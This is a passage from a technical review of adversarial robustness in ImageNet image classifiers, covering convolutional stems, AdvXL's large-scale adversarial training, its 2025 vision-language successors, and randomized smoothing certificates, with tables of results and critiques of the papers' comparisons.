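The l2 norm of a change to a whole ImageNet image can be up to 388 times its l-infinity norm. For a change to one patch of 4 by 4 pixels, which has 48 values, the ratio is at most 7. If the network effectively works on small separate groups of values, training against l-infinity changes might also prepare it for l2 changes. But the convolutional stem of Singh and colleagues mixes neighbouring patches and still improves l2 accuracy, so separate patches cannot be the whole explanation.

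Both changes made the first filter smaller, from 7 by 7 to 4 by 4 pixels in the ResNet and from 4 by 4 to 3 by 3 in ConvNeXt. Singh and colleagues compared two-layer stems for ConvNeXt-T, and their results give some support to the idea that filter size is a cause. In these runs, the stem started from random weights and the rest of the network from normally trained ones.

| First filter | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
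|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
| 5 by 5 | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
| 3 by 3 | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |

Other results count against this explanation. The difference between the 5 by 5 and 3 by 3 versions became negligible when both had ordinary training first. On ViT-S, stems with a 7 by 7 first filter reached up to 33.2% l1 accuracy, compared with 27.0% for the 3 by 3 design. Singh and colleagues chose the 3 by 3 stem for ViT-S because its l-infinity accuracy was 3 to 4 points higher, a small example of how focusing on l-infinity can lead researchers to reject a design that does better in another norm.

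*Robust Principles*, a later study by Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), offers a partial explanation. It tested different stems on a ResNet-50 with fast adversarial training. A stem with separate 4 by 4 patches gave 31.7% accuracy under a 10-step l-infinity attack. Moving the same filter three, two or one pixels at a time, so that neighbouring areas overlapped more, raised accuracy to 32.4%, 32.8% and 33.2%, respectively. Peng and colleagues attribute the benefit of convolutional stems to this overlap and to the more gradual shrinking of the image. The study used only l-infinity attacks and found differences of at most 1.5 points, so it does not explain the much larger gains in l2 and l1.

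Other components also affect robustness to the two norms differently, which makes a single cause harder to identify. Croce and Hein found that replacing the ReLU activation function with GELU, a smooth alternative, raised the original ResNet's l-infinity accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered its l2 accuracy by 3.1 points. In a ResNet with a patch stem, the same replacement improved both. Adding Layer Scale, a ConvNeXt component that multiplies each block's output by learned factors, raised l-infinity accuracy from 36.5% to 37.9% but lowered l2 accuracy from 36.7% to 29.5%. With 1,000 test images, the l-infinity gain is small enough to be noise, but the l2 loss is not.

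### More attack steps

Extra attack steps add little robustness with this recipe. After 50 epochs, a ConvNeXt-T with the new stem reached 46.4% l-infinity accuracy with one step and 47.5% with two, which required 50% more passes. A third step raised l-infinity accuracy by 0.7 points for the 300-epoch ConvNeXt-T and 0.1 points for the 250-epoch ConvNeXt-B, while l2 and l1 accuracy changed by less than 0.6 points. By comparison, heavy augmentation added 5.3 points to the 50-epoch ConvNeXt-T without additional passes.

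Training for more epochs also adds little robustness for the compute it uses. Going from 50 to 300 epochs raised ConvNeXt-T's l-infinity accuracy by 2.0 points but took six times as many passes. The training recipe matters more than the number of epochs. An earlier ConvNeXt-T from another group reached 44.4% after 220 passes per image, while Singh and colleagues' patch-stem version reached 46.5% after 150, although their count leaves out the ordinary training.

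Single-step training can still fail on ImageNet at the standard radius of 4/255, at least without a random start. Croce and Hein trained a ConvNeXt-T and a modified ResNet-50 at this radius with one FGSM step from the clean image, and both suffered catastrophic overfitting. They had to use two steps for the ConvNeXt-T and three for the ResNet. The one-step ConvNeXt-T of Singh and colleagues did not collapse, as its 46.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack shows.

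### Doubling the radius to 8/255

Singh and colleagues obtained their networks for a radius of 8/255 by fine-tuning their 4/255 networks at the larger radius for 25 epochs. The table includes XCiT-L, a transformer that another group trained separately for each radius. Each robust accuracy is for the radius used in training that network.

| Network | Clean, 4/255 training | Robust at 4/255 | Clean, 8/255 training | Robust at 8/255 |
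|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 72.6% | 48.1% | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 72.7% | 49.5% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 75.3% | 54.4% | 71.7% | 33.2% |
| XCiT-L | 73.8% | 47.6% | 69.2% | 28.7% |

Doubling the radius to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points and robust accuracy by about 20 points. Most of the drop in robust accuracy comes from testing at the larger radius, and training at that radius recovers only a little of it. The 250-epoch ConvNeXt-B scored 30.4% at 8/255 without training at that radius, only 3 points less than the fine-tuned network, which started from the 50-epoch version.

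Fine-tuning is nevertheless an efficient way to reach the larger radius. It takes 75 passes per image, and it gave ConvNeXt-T slightly better robust accuracy than XCiT-L, which has more than three times as many parameters. Singh and colleagues tested the 8/255 networks only in l-infinity. Kang and colleagues had found that l-infinity training beyond 4/255 made a ResNet-50 less robust to most other attacks, so the larger radius may also have made these networks less robust to other attacks.

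### Test resolution

Singh and colleagues trained all their networks on images of 224 by 224 pixels but also tested them at sizes from 192 to 384. Robust accuracy peaked above the training size, at 256 or 288 pixels, because the benefit of higher resolution outweighed the advantage a larger image gives an l-infinity attacker. For the 250-epoch ConvNeXt-B, going from 224 to 256 pixels raised clean accuracy from 75.9% to 76.9% and robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%. At a radius of 8/255, the attacker's advantage grows faster with image size, and robust accuracy fell from 30.4% at 224 pixels to 27.9% at 320.

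For l2 and l1, a fixed radius has the opposite effect, because the attacker must spread the same total budget over more values. Wang and colleagues list scores at two resolutions for a ConvNeXt-L that Singh and colleagues trained with the convolutional stem.

| Test | 224 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 57.7% | 59.4% |
| l2, radius 2 | 47.0% | 56.2% |
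| l1, radius 75 | 22.2% | 33.8% |

The network is the same in both columns, but its l2 accuracy rises by 9 points and its l1 accuracy by almost 12. A 320-pixel image has about twice as many values as a 224-pixel one. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, an l2 radius of 2 at 320 pixels allows the same change per value as a radius of 1.4 at 224 pixels. Likewise, an l1 radius of 75 at 320 pixels is equivalent to one of 37 at 224 pixels.

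To keep the change per value constant for an image R pixels wide, the radii must grow with the resolution:

$$\epsilon_2(R) = 2\cdot\frac{R}{224}, \qquad \epsilon_1(R) = 75\cdot\Big(\frac{R}{224}\Big)^2$$

At 320 pixels this gives about 2.9 for l2 and 153 for l1. Singh and colleagues repeated their l2 tests on 1,000 images using the l2 formula, and the gains from higher resolution became marginal. Most of the 9-point l2 gain in the table therefore probably comes from a weaker attack. A similar correction would presumably remove much of the l1 gain, but they did not report that test.

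The rescaled radius is not the only fair choice. Singh and colleagues point out that it also lets the attacker change more pixels completely. At 320 pixels, for example, the attacker can change eight values across their full range instead of four. Eight values are the same fraction of the larger image, but an attacker who concentrates the change may not need to change that many. Comparisons of l2 or l1 accuracy across resolutions therefore need to include both the image size and the radius. This matters for AdvXL, whose largest models finished training on 336-pixel images and were scored at fixed l2 and l1 radii of 2 and 75.

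## AdvXL: training on a billion images

Before 2024, the most robust ImageNet networks had about 200 million parameters and were trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. With AdvXL, Wang and colleagues trained a network with one billion parameters on a collection of more than a billion web images. They used only l-infinity attacks in training, but the network was also much more robust to l2 and l1 attacks than earlier networks.

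### Training in stages

AdvXL uses small images and weak attacks for most of the training, and full-size images and stronger attacks only at the end:

1. In pre-training, the network sees images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels. Each attack takes a single step of 4/255.
2. In fine-tuning, which is much shorter, the images measure 224 by 224 pixels and each attack takes three steps.
3. The two largest networks have a third, even shorter stage with images of 336 by 336 pixels.

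As in fast training, smaller images reduce computation. A vision transformer's computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches, so halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter of the patches and roughly a quarter of the computation.

For the largest network, ViT-g/14, Wang and colleagues reduced the pre-training images further, to 84 pixels, and used two attack steps. An 84-pixel image has 36 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, compared with 256 for a 224-pixel image. The network trained on 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels, 38.4 million at 224 and 6.4 million at 336. This is about 15.5 billion forward-backward passes by the K+1 rule, only 3.5 times as many as for the ResNet-152 baseline of 2018. Pre-training accounts for about nine tenths of the compute.

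### Captions in place of labels

Web images come with captions instead of class labels. To use them, Wang and colleagues rely on CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers, or vectors. AdvXL takes a text encoder that has already had this training, keeps its weights fixed, and trains only the image encoder. For a batch of n images and their captions, the loss is

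$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{\exp(h^T_i\cdot h^I_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h^T_i\cdot h^I_j/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(h^I_i\cdot h^T_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h^I_i\cdot h^T_j/\tau)}\right]$$

Here hᴵ and hᵀ are the image and caption vectors, scaled to length 1, and τ is a learned constant that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The first term is small when each caption matches its own image better than the other images in the batch, and the second is small when each image matches its own caption best. The attack changes only the images to raise this loss, which moves each image's vector away from its caption's vector and towards those of the wrong captions.

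The size of the text encoder hardly affects robust accuracy. A ViT-L/16 trained on web images scored 62.2% or 62.3% with each of three encoder sizes.

### Accuracy lost to the shortcuts

Wang and colleagues tested each shortcut on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone, with 200 epochs of pre-training. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack. The networks in the table differ only in their pre-training images, and all received the same full-size fine-tuning.

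| Pre-training images | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 1.0 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Resized to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Resized to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Resized to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| One block, a quarter of the image | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| A random quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

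Pre-training at 112 pixels cuts compute by 75% and lowers robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Removing three quarters of the patches saves as much compute but lowers robust accuracy by 5 to 8 points. Shrinking the image probably does less harm because the whole object is still visible.

The 75% saving applies only to pre-training, although the paper presents it as a cut in total computation. Fine-tuning uses few samples, but each needs four passes at full size, so in this experiment it takes about as much compute as pre-training. With fine-tuning included, the saving is closer to 60%. The difference is unimportant for the largest networks because their pre-training is much longer.

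Without fine-tuning, the network pre-trained at 112 pixels had 68.5% clean accuracy and 39.3% under PGD. Fine-tuning raised these figures by 4.5 and 13.2 points. Most of the robust gain comes from training at full size, since fine-tuning with one attack step already gave 50.6% and the stronger three-step attack gave 52.5%. Wang and colleagues found that spending the same compute on more pre-training instead gave much worse results.

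Stronger attacks during pre-training did not improve robustness. With one, two and three attack steps, robust accuracy after fine-tuning was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 73.0% to 71.8%. Pre-training with one step instead of three therefore halves the compute with no measurable loss of robustness. It also shows no sign of catastrophic overfitting, which would have left accuracy under PGD near zero before fine-tuning.

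### Model size, data and schedule

The next experiments used larger networks and three more datasets. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labelled images in 19,000 classes. LAION-400M has 400 million web images with captions, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion. Compute is measured in units of 10¹⁰ GFLOPs and again counts only forward passes.

| Network | Training data | Pre-training samples | Compute | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
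|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
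| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, increasing network size soon brings little benefit. Going from ViT-B to ViT-L adds 2.2 points of robust accuracy, but going to ViT-H adds only 0.2 more for over three times the compute. On ImageNet-21K, ViT-H leads ViT-L by 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks need more data to be worth training. The ImageNet-21K comparison doesn't fully isolate network size, because ViT-H was pre-trained on smaller images with two attack steps instead of one.

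The effect of data alone is clearest for ViT-L. Switching from ImageNet to ImageNet-21K, with the same number of samples and the same compute, adds 1.4 points of robust accuracy and 1.0 point of clean accuracy. Tripling the number of samples then adds another 2.2 points and doubles the compute. Wang and colleagues found diminishing gains from longer training on ImageNet, so the longer schedule seems to help mainly when it adds new images.

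For the web datasets, these runs don't separate the effect of the data from that of the training schedule. ViT-H gains 7.7 points when training moves from ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B, but the number of samples also grows 6.5-fold and captions replace the labels. Wang and colleagues saw no saturation at this scale, though a single run on DataComp-1B cannot show where the gains would level off.

More compute seems to improve robustness only a little on a fixed dataset, and considerably more when the dataset grows too. In the three ImageNet runs above, compute grows by a factor of 11 and robust accuracy by a factor of only 1.05, an exponent of about 0.02. Between the first and last rows, where the data also grow, the exponent is about 0.06, so a tenfold increase in compute would raise robust accuracy from 55% to about 63%. This difference helps to explain why Debenedetti and colleagues found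 an exponent of only about 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

Scale also changes which architecture is better. With training on ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B reached 54.2% accuracy under PGD, 1.7 points more than ViT-B. With training on LAION-400M, ViT-L reached 62.2%, 3.7 points more than ConvNeXt-L. Wang and colleagues did not get a Swin transformer, the leading design on RobustBench, to train well on small images. At 112 pixels, its last stage has a 3 by 3 grid of cells, smaller than the 7 by 7 windows it uses to process them.

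### The largest networks

Wang and colleagues tested the two largest networks with AutoAttack on the RobustBench images, at the radii that Singh and colleagues used (4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 75 for l1). The table also includes the earlier networks they used for comparison.

| Network | Compute | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, Singh and colleagues, at 320 pixels | 1.8 | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
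| Swin-L | 5.3 | 78.9% | 59.6% | – | – |
| AdvXL, ViT-H/14 | 39.6 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 63.4 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

ViT-g/14 beats the previous best l-infinity accuracy by 11.4 points, using about 12 times the compute of Swin-L. It beats ViT-H/14 by only 1.2 points, with 60% more compute and the same clean accuracy. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the data and the long training schedule rather than the last increase in model size.

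The paper lists 304 million parameters for ViT-H/14, which is the usual size of a ViT-L. The released weights show that this is a misprint. The weights file on the *AdvXL-ViT-H14* download page of UCSC-VLAA, the group's laboratory at UC Santa Cruz, is 2.53 gigabytes, or about 632 million parameters at four bytes each. The same calculation for the 4.05-gigabyte file on UCSC-VLAA's *AdvXL-ViT-g14* page gives 1,013 million, which matches the paper. The compute listed for ViT-H/14 also fits 632 million parameters and is about twice what a network of 304 million would need. A plot of robustness against model size based on the paper's table would place this network at about half its real size.

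Wang and colleagues estimate that training on all 5.12 billion samples at full resolution with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times AdvXL's actual compute, or about 250 times Swin-L's. The estimate is right if full resolution means 336 pixels. A 336-pixel image has 16 times as many patches as an 84-pixel one, and three attack steps need four passes instead of three, so each sample takes about 21 times as much computation. But Swin-L and most other robust networks trained at 224 pixels. Without the two-stage schedule, the same run at that size would still have been impractical, taking about 8 or 9 times AdvXL's actual compute and roughly 100 times Swin-L's.

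### Test resolution and the other two norms

Wang and colleagues describe the l2 and l1 results as exceptional generalization, because the network was not trained on either kind of attack. It outperforms the ConvNeXt-L by 14.2 points in l2 and 12.9 in l1. The significance of these margins depends on the size of the test images, since an attack with a fixed l2 or l1 radius is weaker on a larger image.

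Wang and colleagues report that the ConvNeXt-L was tested at 320 pixels, but they give no test size for their own two networks, either in the paper or in the instructions published with the code. The most likely size is 336 pixels, which both networks used at the end of training. The table gives the equivalent radii at 224 pixels for changes spread evenly across the image.

| Test size | l2 radius of 2 | l1 radius of 75 |
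|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 2.0 | 75 |
| 320 pixels | 1.4 | 37 |
| 336 pixels | 1.3 | 33 |

If AdvXL was tested at 336 pixels, the attacks were slightly weaker than those on the ConvNeXt-L at 320. Judging by how much the ConvNeXt-L gained between 224 and 320 pixels, this would add only 1 or 2 points to AdvXL's margin in each norm. If AdvXL was tested at 224 pixels, the attacks were stronger than those on the ConvNeXt-L, and the true margins are larger than the published ones. The comparison would be misleading only if it used the ConvNeXt-L's lower scores at 224 pixels, which would make the gains look like 23 and 25 points.

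AdvXL also has an advantage at high resolution because its training ended with 336-pixel images, while Singh and colleagues used larger images only for testing.

The choice of the ConvNeXt-L as the previous best is harder to defend. The ViT-B that Singh and colleagues trained for 250 epochs had 56.3% accuracy under l2 attack and 32.1% under l1 attack at 224 pixels, nearly matching the ConvNeXt-L at 320. If larger test images helped this ViT-B as much as they helped the ConvNeXt-L, it would reach about 65% and 44%, and AdvXL's lead would shrink to roughly 5 points in l2 and 3 in l1. This estimate is crude because image size may affect a transformer differently. But the ViT-B has less than a tenth of the parameters of ViT-g/14 and was trained on ImageNet alone, so part of AdvXL's gain in these norms may come from using a transformer rather than from scale.

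Higher clean accuracy explains some of the gain too, but not all of it. The l2 attack lowers accuracy from its clean level by 22.0 points for ConvNeXt-L and 13.5 for ViT-g/14. The l1 attack lowers it by 44.4 and 37.2 points. AdvXL therefore resists both attacks better, though the l1 attack still succeeds on almost half of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. Its union accuracy can be at most 46.7%, even at this small l1 radius.

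Wang and colleagues report l2 and l1 accuracy only for the two largest networks, whose scores differ by less than a point in each norm. For the scaling runs, they report only l-infinity accuracy. Testing the smaller networks in the other norms would show whether l2 and l1 robustness grows with the data, and would need no further training.

All the AdvXL scores above come from Wang and colleagues' own tests, and the networks are not in the RobustBench model table. The weights are public, so other groups can repeat the tests, but doing so takes a lot of computation for a network of this size. Running AutoAttack on 5,000 test images at 336 pixels would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs for ViT-g/14's forward passes alone, more than a quarter of the compute listed for training Swin-L.

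### Successors in 2025

Two members of the AdvXL team extended the approach to models that combine images and language. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP image encoder, ΔCLIP, against attacks from the start. They used DataComp-1B with a mixture of original and machine-written captions, and again kept the text encoder fixed. Training had three stages:

| Image size | Samples | Attack steps | l-infinity radius |
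|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 224 pixels | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
| 336 pixels | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's chips. Based on the K+1 rule and the number of patches, the image encoder needed about three times as much compute as AdvXL's ViT-H/14, mainly because the later training stages were much longer and the first stage used larger images.

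ΔCLIP is a zero-shot classifier, which compares an image with the encoded class names and needs no training on the dataset it is tested on. On ImageNet it had 74.8% clean accuracy and 60.0% under l-infinity attack at 4/255. The 60.0% is not comparable with AdvXL's 71.0%, because AdvXL's training data included ImageNet. ΔCLIP's test was also easier, with only two of AutoAttack's four attacks and 1,000 images.

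The fairer comparison is with TeCoA and FARE, two earlier methods that briefly fine-tune an ordinary CLIP encoder against attacks on ImageNet images. In the same test, the best version of TeCoA had 42.5% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and the best version of FARE had 35.4%. The gap is far wider on some other datasets, such as photographs of car models, where ΔCLIP scored 88.0% under attack, FARE 12.7% and TeCoA 8.5%. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that brief fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet. ΔCLIP is also a larger network with larger input images, so its lead does not come from the training method alone. On satellite images it did worse than both, with 5.0% under attack.

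In a second round of adversarial training, ΔCLIP served as the image encoder for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and the combined model trained on images altered to make it predict the wrong next word. At a radius of 8/255, this raised accuracy on a question-answering test from 41.1% to 52.4% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 74.8% to 69.5%. The same training failed completely when LLaVA had an ordinary CLIP encoder. In another test, the attacker used changes of up to 16/255 to try to make the model output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. The attack succeeded in 2 of 60 attempts, compared with 16 when LLaVA had a TeCoA encoder and 39 when it had a FARE encoder.

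This work extends adversarial training to new tasks, but it used only l-infinity attacks in training and testing, so it does not show whether ΔCLIP shares AdvXL's resistance to l2 and l1 changes.

Reaching this level of robustness may not require web images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combined larger models with synthetic training data and reached 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. If the attacks used the standard l-infinity radius of 4/255, this matches AdvXL's result, because the half-point difference is within the sampling error of a 5,000-image test. During training, the loss oscillated and the network began to overfit to the attacked training images, so the researchers had to adjust the training method as well as add data.

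## Randomized smoothing: certified robustness in l2

Even when all of AutoAttack's attacks fail on an image, a small change that makes the network misclassify it may still exist. A certified defence guarantees that no such change exists within a stated radius. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the class the network predicts most often. In 2019 it was the only certified defence known to work on full-size ImageNet images, and it usually certifies robustness in l2 rather than l-infinity.

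The first certified ImageNet classifier, PixelDP, guaranteed correct answers on 16% of test images at an l2 radius of 0.5. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) raised this to 49%, partly by proving a larger radius from the same kind of vote.

### The vote and the certified radius

Smoothing starts from a base classifier f, which can be any network. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often when every pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ:

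$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose f chooses the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change with an l2 norm below R can then alter the answer of g, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.9.

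Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates them:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many fall into that class.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p_A on the true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p_A is above one half, set p_B to 1 − p_A and return the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

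If σ = 0.5 and the network recognises the terrier in 90,000 of the 100,000 copies of a photograph, the lower bound is about 0.897. Since Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.265, or about 0.63. If the network had recognised the terrier in 90 of only 100 copies, the bound would be about 0.77 and the radius 0.37.

Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.9 for σ = 0.5 and 3.8 for σ = 1. More noise allows larger radii but also hides more of the image. The smoothed ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 67%, 57% and 44% at these three noise levels.

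### Why the certificate is an l2 ball

An attacker who adds a change δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier would lose the most votes from this shift, among all those that give the top class a share of at least p_A on the original image. The worst one is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its share for the top class falls to

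$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

With two classes, the answer stays the same as long as this share is above one half, which is true exactly when the length of δ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Only the length matters, because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction.

The result is also tight, because for any longer change, some base classifier has the same vote shares on the original image but a different top class on the altered one. Vote shares under Gaussian noise can therefore certify nothing outside this l2 ball. The noise determines the norm here, whereas the choice of norm in adversarial training is largely a convention.

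Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise, so they can have larger certified radii even though the formula does not contain the number of pixels. If a classifier first averages each 2 by 2 block of pixels, the noise in the averaged image is half as strong. An image with twice the width and height can therefore take twice the noise and have twice the certified radius. An l2 change spread evenly over the larger image must also double to change each pixel value by the same amount.

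### The cost of the copies

The base classifier must recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images. This needs no attack steps, so each image takes only one forward-backward pass per epoch. Most of the extra compute is used after training.

Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. At that rate, all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, as *RRISE* (2026) also notes. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with fast adversarial training in about 48 GPU-hours on the same type of card, so certifying the validation set would take about 30 times as long. Researchers therefore usually certify 500 or 1,000 images, which leaves a sampling error of about 2 percentage points.

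A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, the program took 0.15 seconds per image, classified 65% of test images correctly and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies it took 15 seconds, classified 69% correctly and abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause abstentions because the certificate covers only the ideal classifier g. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, so the program abstains even though g would still be right.

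*RRISE* tries to avoid most of the sampling by training a second network to predict the vote shares. A single calibration then converts that network's predictions into radii that hold with high probability.

### Certified accuracy at radii of 0.5, 1 and 2

Each table cell gives certified accuracy, followed in brackets by the clean accuracy of the same smoothed classifier. The papers report results for the best noise level at each radius, so no single classifier reaches all the figures in a row.

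| Method | l2, 0.5 | l2, 1 | l2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, noise in training | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (44%) |
| Salman, Yang and colleagues, noise and attacks in training | 56% (65%) | 43% (54%) | 27% (40%) |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion denoiser | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |

The noise level strongly affects how many images can be certified. Of the three levels, only σ = 1 can certify a radius of 2, but with it the diffusion method certifies 50.0% of images at radius 0.5 instead of 71.1%.

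The second row comes from Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They combined smoothing with adversarial training, but attacked the smoothed classifier instead of the base network. The attack looks for an l2 change that lowers the average probability of the correct class y over the noisy copies:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \epsilon} \Big(-\log \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[F(x'+\eta)_y\big]\Big)$$

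Here F(·)_y is the base network's probability for the correct class. On CIFAR-10, this led to higher certified accuracy than ordinary adversarial training of the base network. The guarantee still comes from the vote, and the attacks only help train a base network whose predictions are more consistent under noise.

The attack estimates the average from several noisy copies, which multiplies the compute. On ImageNet, Salman, Yang and colleagues used only one copy, so the attack was close to an ordinary l2 attack on a noisy image. Certified accuracy still rose by 6 to 8 points over the first row. Training a ResNet-50 on four V100 GPUs took two days with noise alone and up to six days with attacks. This threefold increase matches the K+1 rule for their longest attack, which had two steps.

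### A diffusion model as denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, certified existing networks without training anything for ImageNet. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise of many different strengths. In such a model, each timestep t has a constant α_t that fixes how much noise the training images contain. To smooth with noise level σ, the program finds the timestep where

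$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

The method multiplies the noisy image by √α_t, runs the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model and classifier together count as one base classifier, so the proof applies unchanged. The ImageNet version combined a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT, a transformer with 305 million parameters and 88.6% clean accuracy. It used 10,000 noisy copies of the image per certificate.

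Diffusion models normally generate an image in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues found that the full process produced sharper images but sometimes invented details from a different class, while a single step produced a blurrier but more faithful image. Training on a wide range of noise levels, as diffusion models do, also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier's accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that noise level and 72.3% with one trained in the standard diffusion way.

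The classifier in this method was trained on more data than earlier smoothed networks, which may account for part of the improvement. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. Certified accuracy was 63.0% for a classifier trained with additional data and 55.7% for one trained without it. But fine-tuning the second classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%. They did not run this comparison on ImageNet.

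The method's advantage disappears at large radii. At radius 2, the table by Carlini and colleagues lists 29.5% for their method and 30.4% for an earlier one, DRT, although they claim the best results on ImageNet up to that radius. At radius 3, their method reached 13.1% and DRT 23.4%. They suspect that the diffusion model adds false content when the noise is very strong. The smaller number of copies may also contribute. At σ = 1, certifying a radius of 3 allows at most 3 wrong answers among 10,000 copies but about 100 among 100,000, a rate about three times as high.

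Later work improved the results at intermediate radii. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) combined diffusion denoising with networks trained for smoothing, then smoothed again locally around each denoised image. They report 53.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.5, compared with 36.0% for their best baseline. DRT had already reached 39.8% at this radius in Carlini and colleagues' table, so the gain over published results is closer to 13 points. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses a remaining weakness, the mismatch between denoised images and the clean images the classifier was trained on.

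### The limits of smoothing in l-infinity

An l2 certificate of radius R also guarantees an l-infinity radius of R/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. On ImageNet √d is 388, so an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.33/255. With this conversion, Salman, Yang and colleagues obtained at most 38.2% certified accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 1/255.

Certifying the standard l-infinity radius of 4/255 would require an l2 certificate of 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of at least 1.6, which is larger than the full range of a pixel value. None of the classifiers in the table can certify any image at this radius.

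Cohen and colleagues had hoped that other noise distributions might suit other norms. In 2020, three papers showed that this hope fails for l-infinity if the certificate uses only the votes. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered any noise distribution that gives robustness at radius ε in an lp norm with p > 2, whatever the base classifier. They proved that for 99% of the pixel values the noise must satisfy

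$$\mathbb{E}[\eta_i^2] = \Omega\Big(d^{\,1-2/p}\,\epsilon^2\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^2}\Big)$$

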